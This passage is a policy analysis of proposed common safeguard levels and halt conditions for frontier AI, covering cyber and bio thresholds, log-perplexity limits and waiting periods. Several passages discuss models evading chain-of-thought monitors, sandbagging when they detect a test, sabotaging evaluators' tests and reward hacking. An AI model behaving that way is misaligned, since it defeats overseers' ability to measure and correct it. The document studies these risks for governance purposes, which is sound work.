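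Agreed wording can also cover too much. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that "many models already" met its threshold for novel biological weapons if the text was taken at face value. Anthropic considered that reading too literal and said it would probably revise the text.

Thresholds for cyberattacks differ more. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

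Two models released in April 2026 show why shared capability thresholds matter. Evaluators had each model attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classified its model as High, added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. The stronger model, Mythos Preview, triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy, so any precautions Anthropic took were voluntary.

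### A common trigger for cyber risk

Anterola and colleagues propose that every developer strengthen its safeguards once its model can complete the whole simulated attack. No model had done so before 2026, so they regard the first success as a real change in ability and as a threshold that is harder to dispute than, say, 5 per cent. They would add higher thresholds for finding new software flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets without human help.

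The test must specify how much computing the model may use, because models get further with more computing and the gains have not levelled off. The proposal allows 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It also requires evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance, because a model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts would fail all ten attempts about 60 per cent of the time.

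To stop one lucky run from triggering the rule, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval, the range of success rates consistent with the results, to be above zero. With the interval they chose, a single success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.25 per cent, so one lucky run can still trigger the rule. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1 per cent would solve the problem, since two successes in ten put it at about 2.5 per cent.

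### From capability to expected harm

The trigger identifies a dangerous model but does not show how much protection it needs. To estimate that, Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm for each type of attack:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The analysis starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this among ten types of attack, using numbers chosen so that the total matches the estimate.

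For phishing and account theft, for example, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10 per cent success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, which comes to $80 billion a year. They assume that a model like Mythos Preview would add 20 per cent more attempts, of which 12 per cent would succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion.

The estimate for ransomware against large companies assumes 5,000 extra attacks and a loss of $4 million per success. Applying the 60 per cent success rate taken directly from the simulated network gives $12 billion in losses. All ten types of attack together add $67.9 billion in losses a year if anyone can use the model through a public service. This total leaves out any help the model gives to criminals who would have attacked anyway.

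The next step is to multiply the harm by a number that reflects how the developer releases the model. This multiplier is 1 for public access and 2 for downloadable weights, because users can copy a downloaded model, retrain it and remove its safety features. Under trusted access, which requires customers to prove who they are, the multiplier depends on the attacker. It is 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who rarely pass identity checks, and 0.09 for the most capable states, which can pose as legitimate customers. All these multipliers are assumptions.

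| Form of release | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year, a figure from California's SB 53, as a benchmark for acceptable harm. To meet it, safeguards would have to prevent about 98.5 per cent of the $67.9 billion in harm that public access would cause. This would be a substantive safeguard level, and auditors could test a developer against it by measuring how many impostors pass its identity checks, how often users get around its filters and how easily criminals take over accounts.

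The paper stresses that the 1.5 per cent figure is an illustration. The figure depends heavily on the inputs: the safeguards could let through about 7 per cent if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, but only 0.7 per cent if it costs $1 trillion. The benchmark is also an imperfect match, because SB 53's $1 billion refers to a single incident, while most of the estimated harm comes from huge numbers of small crimes.

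Another problem is the success rate for attacks on large companies. Anterola and colleagues use 60 per cent, but when they multiply the chances of success at each stage, they get 8.4 per cent. They report the discrepancy but do not resolve it.

The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of the same models to find and repair flaws. About 73 per cent of the estimated harm comes from simple, high-volume crimes, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of that harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, still far above the benchmark.

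The firmest conclusion is that the harm from public access to such a model would exceed the $1 billion benchmark across the whole range of estimates for cybercrime. But on the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm, almost all of it through simple crime. The benchmark would therefore rule out public access to much weaker models too, which suggests that it is too strict or that the estimates for simple crime are too high. The proposed trigger avoids this problem because it depends only on the simulated attack, not on the dollar figures.

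### Why biology has no number

The formula gives no usable figure for biological weapons because nobody can observe any of its three terms. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare in modern times that their frequency is effectively zero. No one has measured how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these quantities, but they have no past attacks to check their estimates against.

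Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. The attacker has to succeed at all of them, so help with one stage may achieve little. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of planning correctly and a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at all five other stages. A model that guarantees a correct plan raises the overall chance only from 0.5 to 1 per cent.

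Existing tests mostly cover planning and technical knowledge, where models already score highly, and there is no agreed way to test how much models help with formulation or delivery. The practical stages may also be less of an obstacle than the example suggests, because an attacker may have several ways to acquire materials and laboratory automation could reduce the need for hands-on skill.

Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores for written protocols by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. The later Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so the differences could be due to chance. A model might also detect that it is being tested and give less help than it could.

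The paper therefore describes only what a future threshold should look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps attackers at each stage and how uncertain those estimates are, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The rule would apply if the model multiplied the overall chance of success by more than a set factor, perhaps 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. The increase would have to come mainly from acquisition, formulation and delivery, because those stages now hold attackers back most.

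### Measuring the pace of AI research

Models that automate AI research could speed up every other risk, but there is no precedent for estimating the harm. Anterola and colleagues therefore base their threshold on the speed of AI progress instead. A model crosses it by causing progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They measure progress with an index from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

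They derived this rule from the companies' own thresholds. Anthropic's threshold refers to twice the normal rate of progress, and OpenAI's refers to five times the normal rate for several months. A year at double speed produces two years of progress, and three months at five times the speed produces 15 months of progress, so both gain 12 months over the normal rate.

Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index in April 2026, 16 points more than Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is about 43.6 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of 16.4. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend, well short of the threshold.

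The two companies' rules match only over those periods. A developer that advanced at four times the trend for a year would end up three years ahead of it without ever crossing the proposed threshold, but it would cross Anthropic's if AI had caused the acceleration. Anterola and colleagues chose the less demanding threshold because all three leading companies had implicitly accepted it. Underdal's rule about the least willing party would predict this outcome.

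The rule also detects acceleration only after it has happened, and a company could delay a release to make its progress look slower. Nor can the index show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually fast progress may justify more caution whatever its cause, since defences have less time to catch up.

### Objections to a fixed level

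Uncertain estimates are a poor basis for a binding number, and this applies to security too. Some of RAND's experts believed SL3 would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. But the experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed only over details of SL3. Leaving the number out of the floor doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the developer then has to decide from the same thin evidence, with a financial reason to prefer a lenient answer. A common level does have the disadvantage that, if it is wrong, every developer makes the same mistake.

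Fixed measures also go out of date. Anterola and colleagues rejected one well-known set of hacking exercises because models already solved about 93 per cent of it. Two models had already passed the lowest cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues proposed when they proposed it, so it could not distinguish a barely capable model from a much stronger one. RAND likewise expected its advice on AI-specific defences to change rapidly.

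A floor can deal with much of this by fixing the goal and letting a technical body update the test. The standard can remain "stops criminal syndicates and insiders" even when the defences needed to meet it change. Updating a baseline, however, can hide a growing danger. If regulators kept recalculating the normal pace of AI research, for instance, they might never notice a steady acceleration. The Frontier Model Forum sees the same danger in biological comparisons whose baseline moves with the available tools, but thinks tying the baseline to a fixed year may prove too rigid in the long run.

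A uniform safeguard level suits open-weight models poorly. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the developer has published it. The speaker in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and model weights, set open weights aside as "a whole other situation". Users can also remove any filters, so the developer of a dangerous model could often comply only by keeping the weights private.

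Anterola and colleagues would apply the same limit on harm to every form of release. A model might then be acceptable to offer to trusted customers but not for download. This makes sense if the aim is to limit harm, since a developer's commitment to openness doesn't make its model less useful to criminals. But the limit would burden some companies much more than others. A company that sells access might lose some customers, while one that depends on publishing its weights could lose its entire business model. The limit would apply only to models above the capability threshold, so developers could still release less capable open models.

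A common minimum could also become the most that anyone does. RAND warns that a very prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's own needs towards a set list. A security team might spend its budget on passing an audit while an unusual weakness in its own systems goes unrepaired. This risk is greatest for companies that take extra care mainly to avoid blame, since they could point to their compliance after an accident. However, a higher floor reduces the penalty for being more careful than it requires.

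*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American policy group ARI, proposes a partial answer in which meeting the federal standard would give a developer no immunity and no presumption that it acted properly. A court could then still hold a company liable for ignoring a danger the standard did not cover.

### Who should set the level

ARI argues that government must have the final say, because companies that benefit from weak oversight should not write their own rules. It accepts that developers have essential expertise and should advise. It also claims that no current law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. That is a fair criticism of the American state laws, but it overlooks the European Commission's powers under the AI Act.

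Enforcement is another reason to involve government. Outsiders could already check the proposed cyber trigger, but nobody has the power to enforce it, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. A numerical standard supplies the security requirements, but a RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security standards lists three other things an enforcement regime needs: leadership and institutional capacity, compliance checks and means of enforcement.

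Governments also know more than most companies about attacks by other states. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that regulators could use the experience of the national security community to specify security requirements. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough for SL5 without government help. Developers probably know more than governments about filters and model behaviour, because they work with the systems every day.

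Government control does not guarantee a clear safeguard level. According to ARI, the Trump administration in effect limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a while. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and wants to replace it with a defined procedure. ARI also wants government to do the checking at first, because no established market of independent assessors exists yet.

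### What a floor could fix now

Today, a floor could require SL2 for the weights of any dangerous closed model. Experts broadly agree on what SL2 involves, and much of the necessary guidance exists. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) already directs developers to established standards from NIST, the US standards agency, for protecting unreleased weights. SL3 is a realistic next step, and there is some time to settle the details.

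SL4 needs more agreement about which measures are worth their cost, and regulators could not sensibly demand immediate compliance with SL5. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies cannot add secure buildings and specialised hardware at short notice, so a floor could still require developers to prepare for SL5.

For cyber misuse, regulators could adopt the simulated attack as a common trigger once they correct the statistical rule. They could not justify the 1.5 per cent safeguard level until audits of identity checks, filters and account security replace the assumed multipliers. They could already use the calculation for AI research as a warning sign, but not as proof that AI caused the acceleration.

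For biology, a floor could require safeguards by default until a developer shows that its model is not dangerous. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4. RAND suggests that developers could apply security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed. A numerical threshold would not be possible until there are credible estimates of how much models help with acquisition, formulation and delivery.

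## The case for common halt conditions and limits on development

A floor can set a safeguard level only for dangers that developers know how to guard against. They don't yet know how to supervise a model that does most of the work of building its own successor, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Supporters of halt conditions want every developer to stop at an agreed point until someone has found a way to make the next step safe.

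A working halt condition needs a measurement that gives comparable results across developers' models, a value at which work must stop, and a requirement to meet before work can resume. Suppose developers agreed to stop training any model that completes the 32-step simulated network attack in more than half its attempts. They would resume only after an outside team had spent a month trying to get the model past its monitors and failed. People could dispute every number in this rule and still know what it required developers to do.

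The rule fails if any of the three parts is missing. If developers ran different simulated attacks, one might have to stop while a rival with an equally capable model carried on. If they hadn't agreed to set the limit at "half", each could claim that it hadn't reached it. And if nobody had specified what would lift the halt, a company signing up could not tell whether it would last indefinitely or end as soon as developers grew impatient.

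### A limit based on prediction

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits on AI development. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests basing them partly on *log-perplexity*, or pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

During pretraining, a model reads vast amounts of text and learns to predict the next token. To find its log-perplexity, the developer gives it text that it has not seen before and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The developer then averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

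log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

N is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token. A model that gave every correct token a 50 per cent chance would score 0.69, and one that gave every correct token a 100 per cent chance would score 0, so lower is better.

OpenAI calculates its scores on code from its own internal codebase. The percentages below are typical values worked out from those scores, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

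| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown, but he expects "further transformative capabilities" |

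Pachocki thinks these seemingly small improvements had large effects. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and solutions began to arrive one after another when it moved to the model that scored about 0.76. He thinks research on pretraining could see a similar rush of discoveries as soon as 2027. Models would then be finding better ways to train models, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

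The scores have also started to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted OpenAI's data with a line that has a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the slower rate and less than five months at the faster one. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.

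Log-perplexity has some advantages as the basis for a limit. A developer can measure it during a training run, and so could stop before finishing the model. It also captures gains from better methods, which a limit on computing power misses. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A rule that halted training runs at 10^26 operations, the figure used in the California and New York laws, would not have stopped those models.

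### Making scores comparable

A token can be a whole word or part of one, and developers use different *tokenizers*, the programs that cut text into tokens. The choice of tokenizer affects the score because shorter tokens are usually easier to predict. For instance, "able" is easy to predict after "unbeliev".

Suppose two developers test their models on the same 1,000-byte passage, which is roughly 1,000 English characters. The models predict it equally well, so the negative logarithms add up to 200 for both. But developer A's tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens and developer B's cuts it into 300.

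| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the passage | 200 | 200 |
| Number of tokens | 250 | 300 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Bits per byte | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Under a common limit of 0.70 per token, B would have to stop and A could continue, although neither model is better than the other. Dividing the total by the length of the passage in bytes solves the problem. (The last row also converts the total to bits, the usual unit for this measure, by dividing it by 0.693.)

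Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A limit that doesn't adjust for this would make Anthropic's models look closer to the threshold than they are. Three OpenAI employees replied that the company hadn't made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint is that a company that wants a common rule shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the first version is unfair to them. Pachocki, however, had listed comparison between developers as the first difficulty with his idea.

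Microsoft soon showed that direct comparison is possible. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, quoted by the blogger thezvi, reported a score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, in the same range as the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested that other developers might need to report bits per byte on new test data.

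Test results also depend on the choice of test data. A developer that trains heavily on software will do better on a codebase than one that trains mostly on medical papers, regardless of which model is more capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic warned readers they can compare the shapes of its curve and OpenAI's but not their heights, because the companies use different data and units. A neutral body could make results comparable by writing a common test and keeping it secret.

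Even OpenAI's own series may not be fully consistent. According to thezvi, the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published scores may not correct for this. If the new tokens were longer, the change could have hidden some earlier progress and made the recent acceleration look sharper. The tokenizer change could not have caused the break in 2026, because GPT-4o came out in 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits its test set is small.

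### The missing value and the missing requirement

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date. He forecasts that new abilities may appear in the range of 0.68 to 0.70, so a cautious limit would have to be somewhat above that range.

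Choosing the number would be hard because nobody knows in advance which abilities a model will have at a given score. Pachocki stresses that this was not at all clear beforehand. thezvi also questions how much of the leap in mathematics was due to the lower score, since nearly everything about these models improves over time.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest prediction error a model could reach, which is above zero because text is never completely predictable. If that minimum were 0.60, a model that went from 0.95 to 0.90 would remove one-seventh of its avoidable error, but one that went from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so successive limits would have to get closer together.

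The requirement for lifting the halt also lacks detail. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitors*, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and look for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. These monitors become less useful if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But a new monitor would count as a successor whether it caught 60 per cent of planted sabotage attempts or 99.9 per cent, so the milestone needs a performance standard and someone to test whether the monitor meets it.

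On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took the idea further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. One of its two principles is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. They favour using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to define these thresholds, and would focus the first requirement on whether people can monitor the model. They argue that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind, which is the usual argument for a common floor.

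Altman and Brockman's other principle, which is more unusual, is an evolving limit on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. They want this limit because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Good safeguards would not be enough to lift the limit. It could rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and people's abilities grow, but they leave the ultimate decision to society.

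That second limit needs more than perplexity as a measurement, because perplexity shows whether one model predicts text better than another but not how far either exceeds a person at planning or persuasion. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman described the proposal as "a high-level idea" and added that "the details will matter a lot". It currently has no trigger value, and nobody is responsible for setting one.

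### Models that improve without better prediction

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's own pretraining loss curve, which begins with Claude 1 in 2023. According to 机器之心, the curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, on the company's capability index.

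Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, another Chinese report, summarises them. The most serious is that *reinforcement learning*, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well, can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss.

Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index, on which higher scores are better.

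| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

These examples show that a developer can make large gains while its loss stays flat, but they come from a period when pretraining was improving slowly. thezvi observes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Anthropic's November model also had both a lower loss and a higher index score. A limit on loss might therefore restrain much of developers' current progress, at least until they adapt their methods.

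Kaplan worries that if developers could not improve pretraining, they might rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's own tests, the automated misalignment score fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which may be a sign that this shift would make alignment worse. But that trend is based on only four models, and Kaplan warns that better models are also more likely to notice that they are being tested.

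His remaining objection is that developers could manipulate the measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Developers normally try to minimize their models' loss, but a limit would give them a reason to make it look higher.

Kaplan would instead combine several measures. According to IT之家, these are capability benchmarks run after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. He would add embedded evaluators and a delay before a developer uses a frontier model to build the next one.

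This combination would catch models like o3, but some of the evidence would arrive later, because a developer can run the final benchmarks only on a finished model. The people who run such a system would also still have to make the most important choices: what index score is too high, and what to do if the index is alarming but the monitoring tests are not. Loss would still be useful as an early warning, and Pachocki never proposed using it alone.

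The two companies disagree less about monitoring than their dispute suggests. Kaplan accepts that more capable pretrained models can reason more without showing it, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when asked to. He still thinks monitoring models can help detect specific misconduct, such as tampering with an evaluation, if developers make them more capable as the models being monitored improve.

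### Gaming and stored-up progress

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, judged OpenAI's idea more favourably. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) assess a simple version in which developers train no model with a lower perplexity than today's level for at least the next few months. This version specifies both the limit and when it lifts, which Pachocki left out.

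They give an extreme example of how a developer could cheat. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would give any token containing one a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test data would give the model an infinitely bad score, even if it were extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but would find it harder to judge a developer that changed its tokenizer or trained its model to predict several tokens at a time, since the developer might have good technical reasons.

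Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps give the model extra training to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. They note that Pachocki doesn't say who would adjudicate, and they give their support assuming a reasonable third party would.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about what researchers would do during the halt. A limit on training runs would not stop researchers from discovering better methods, which their company could store up and use later. Larsen and colleagues call this an *overhang*. If research continued at the 2026 pace during a six-month halt, the stored methods might lower log-perplexity by about 0.08, so the first model after the halt could drop from 0.70 to 0.62 in one step. A rival could also steal the methods, or a developer could break the agreement and catch up quickly.

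An overhang makes a halt less valuable, but not necessarily harmful. Larsen and colleagues argue that the months gained are still worth having unless the later rush does more damage than the delay prevented. They also argue that developers could lift a limit gradually, and they would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well.

Another option is to cap the computing power that developers use for AI research. This would directly slow the discovery of new methods, but companies would keep their computers and could switch them back to research when the cap ended. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers such caps to any rule based on a model's capabilities. He thinks nobody knows how to obtain strong evidence that it is safe to resume development. If he is right, a halt that depends on such evidence could last a very long time, or developers might end it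 on weak evidence.

Larsen and colleagues also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then find ways to build still more capable systems without exceeding the perplexity limit. They see this as a reason to add more limits later, but still think the perplexity limit is worth having because it would show that developers can agree on a real limit.

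### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposals, relies less on a single number. It outlines a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

The first three are mainly procedural. A developer would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and embedded evaluators would judge whether the developer's controls were adequate. To enforce these procedures, Amodei would let the government block a release, training run or internal use that presents an unacceptable risk. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) also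 quotes him on blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Under this plan, the government would decide whether a model was too dangerous. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who would decide. The thresholds still need values, which could come from estimates of expected harm. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the government's power to block models but still expects disputes over its judgements, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them.

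Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a reactor's control rod, which would slow the process and give people time to study each model before it helps build another.

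A developer could sit out the basic wait without making anything safer, but the agency could extend it. If evaluators found on day 50 that the model had sabotaged some of their tests, the agency could keep the restriction in place until the developer fixed the problem. The wait's effectiveness as a substantive halt would therefore depend on what the law required the agency to look for.

Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate how much these waits would delay AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

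| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Single six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days for "dangerous capabilities" in general | Not estimated separately |

The figures for the two waits are medians from very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The delay to pretraining has little effect because research continues during it, although Lifland thinks the forecast slightly understates the effect. These are forecasts about technology that doesn't exist yet, so the comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than the number of months.

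### Fourteen days alone and sixty to ninety by law

Anthropic has voluntarily committed that, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. The legal wait it is asking for is 46 to 76 days longer.

Competition could explain this gap, in which case the gap roughly measures how much ground a developer would lose by being cautious alone. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called even a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If Anthropic alone waited 90 days before using each new model in its research, it could lose its place at the frontier, but it would lose much less ground if Google and OpenAI had to wait too.

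There are other explanations. In a passage quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Anthropic calls its wait "a first small step" and an experiment. A company testing a new rule might start with two weeks even without rivals, if only to learn how to separate safety research from capability research. A government agency might also need more time to study a model than its developers do.

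The two rules may also cover different models. Anthropic's rule applies to every model that advances the frontier, while the legal wait applies only to significantly more capable models. If Anthropic trained four models that advanced the frontier in a year and only one was significantly more capable, it would wait 56 days in total under its own rule and 60 days under a 60-day legal rule.

A law would also improve safety more than Anthropic waiting alone, because rivals could still build a dangerous system during those weeks. Anthropic might therefore reasonably accept a longer wait under a law that slowed the whole industry, even if it would lose no customers by waiting alone.

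The gap is therefore consistent with a large penalty for caution, but it can't be used to measure that penalty. Anthropic's response would be more informative if OpenAI and Google adopted the same 14-day rule. If Anthropic then lengthened its own wait, competition had probably been keeping that wait short.

Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of whether investors expected a large loss. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, but index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

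Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research. An engineer might use a new model to build a better monitor and find that the same technique also makes the next model more capable. A legally required wait would raise the same problem, so embedded evaluators would probably have to examine individual projects to enforce it.

The table compares the main proposals by the parts of a halt condition they supply.

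| Proposal | Measurement | Value that triggers the halt | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's common limits | Log-perplexity and other measures | Not set | A milestone in monitoring |
| Altman and Brockman's capability thresholds | Perplexity and other evaluations | Not set | Sufficient safeguards, with monitoring the first concern |
| The simple version assessed by Larsen and colleagues | Log-perplexity | Today's level | At least a few months |
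| Amodei's power to block models | Capability and risk | "Unacceptable risk", as the government judges it | Matching improvements in safety and security |
| Amodei's waiting period | Whether a new model is much more capable | "Significantly greater capabilities" | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides |
| Anthropic's own wait | Whether a new model advances the frontier | Any advance, as Anthropic judges it | 14 days |

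Most of the proposals with a definite end use time to set it, while those that ask for better safeguards don't define how good the safeguards must be. Pachocki's plan could become a full halt condition if developers agreed on a test, a number and a standard for monitors. Because of competition law, a legislature could impose such a limit more easily than rivals could agree on one.

### Incumbents and regulators

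Some opponents think limits like these would protect the companies proposing them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues in comments reported by Freedom Bunker that large developers can afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules and shutting out competitors. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who would control the kill switch.

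The strength of the first objection depends on the type of rule. Licensed tests and embedded evaluators have fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on a new company trying to reach the frontier. A common limit on capability helps newer companies catch up, because it stops the leaders first. With a limit of 0.75 on OpenAI's scale, for instance, Microsoft could keep improving its 0.819 model while OpenAI waited, and the gap between them would shrink. The leaders would still have more customers, computers and accumulated research.

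Suspicion of Anthropic's motives also has some basis in its recent lobbying. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi discusses a leaked draft bill that the company had shared with Congress. The critic Nathan Calvin complained that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, however, Amodei used his November essay to oppose broad limits on state laws and any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A law on those terms would favor incumbents much less than the draft bill would.

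When Anthropic earlier called for a slowdown, in June, the AI researcher Gary Marcus accused it of "cost-free" rhetoric before its stock market flotation, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. He thought the company wanted people to discuss an option that it didn't plan to take. Even if he was right about the motive, a binding law would take the choice away from the company, so a developer that asked for one only for show would risk Congress passing it.

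Le Pogam's point about regulators is harder to answer. An official with the power to halt a company's research could use it to favour a rival or punish a critic. Amodei's administrative process is meant to prevent this. A published trigger value would also help, because a court could check whether the model had reached it, whereas a less precise condition would require more trust in whoever applies it.

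### China and the length of a halt

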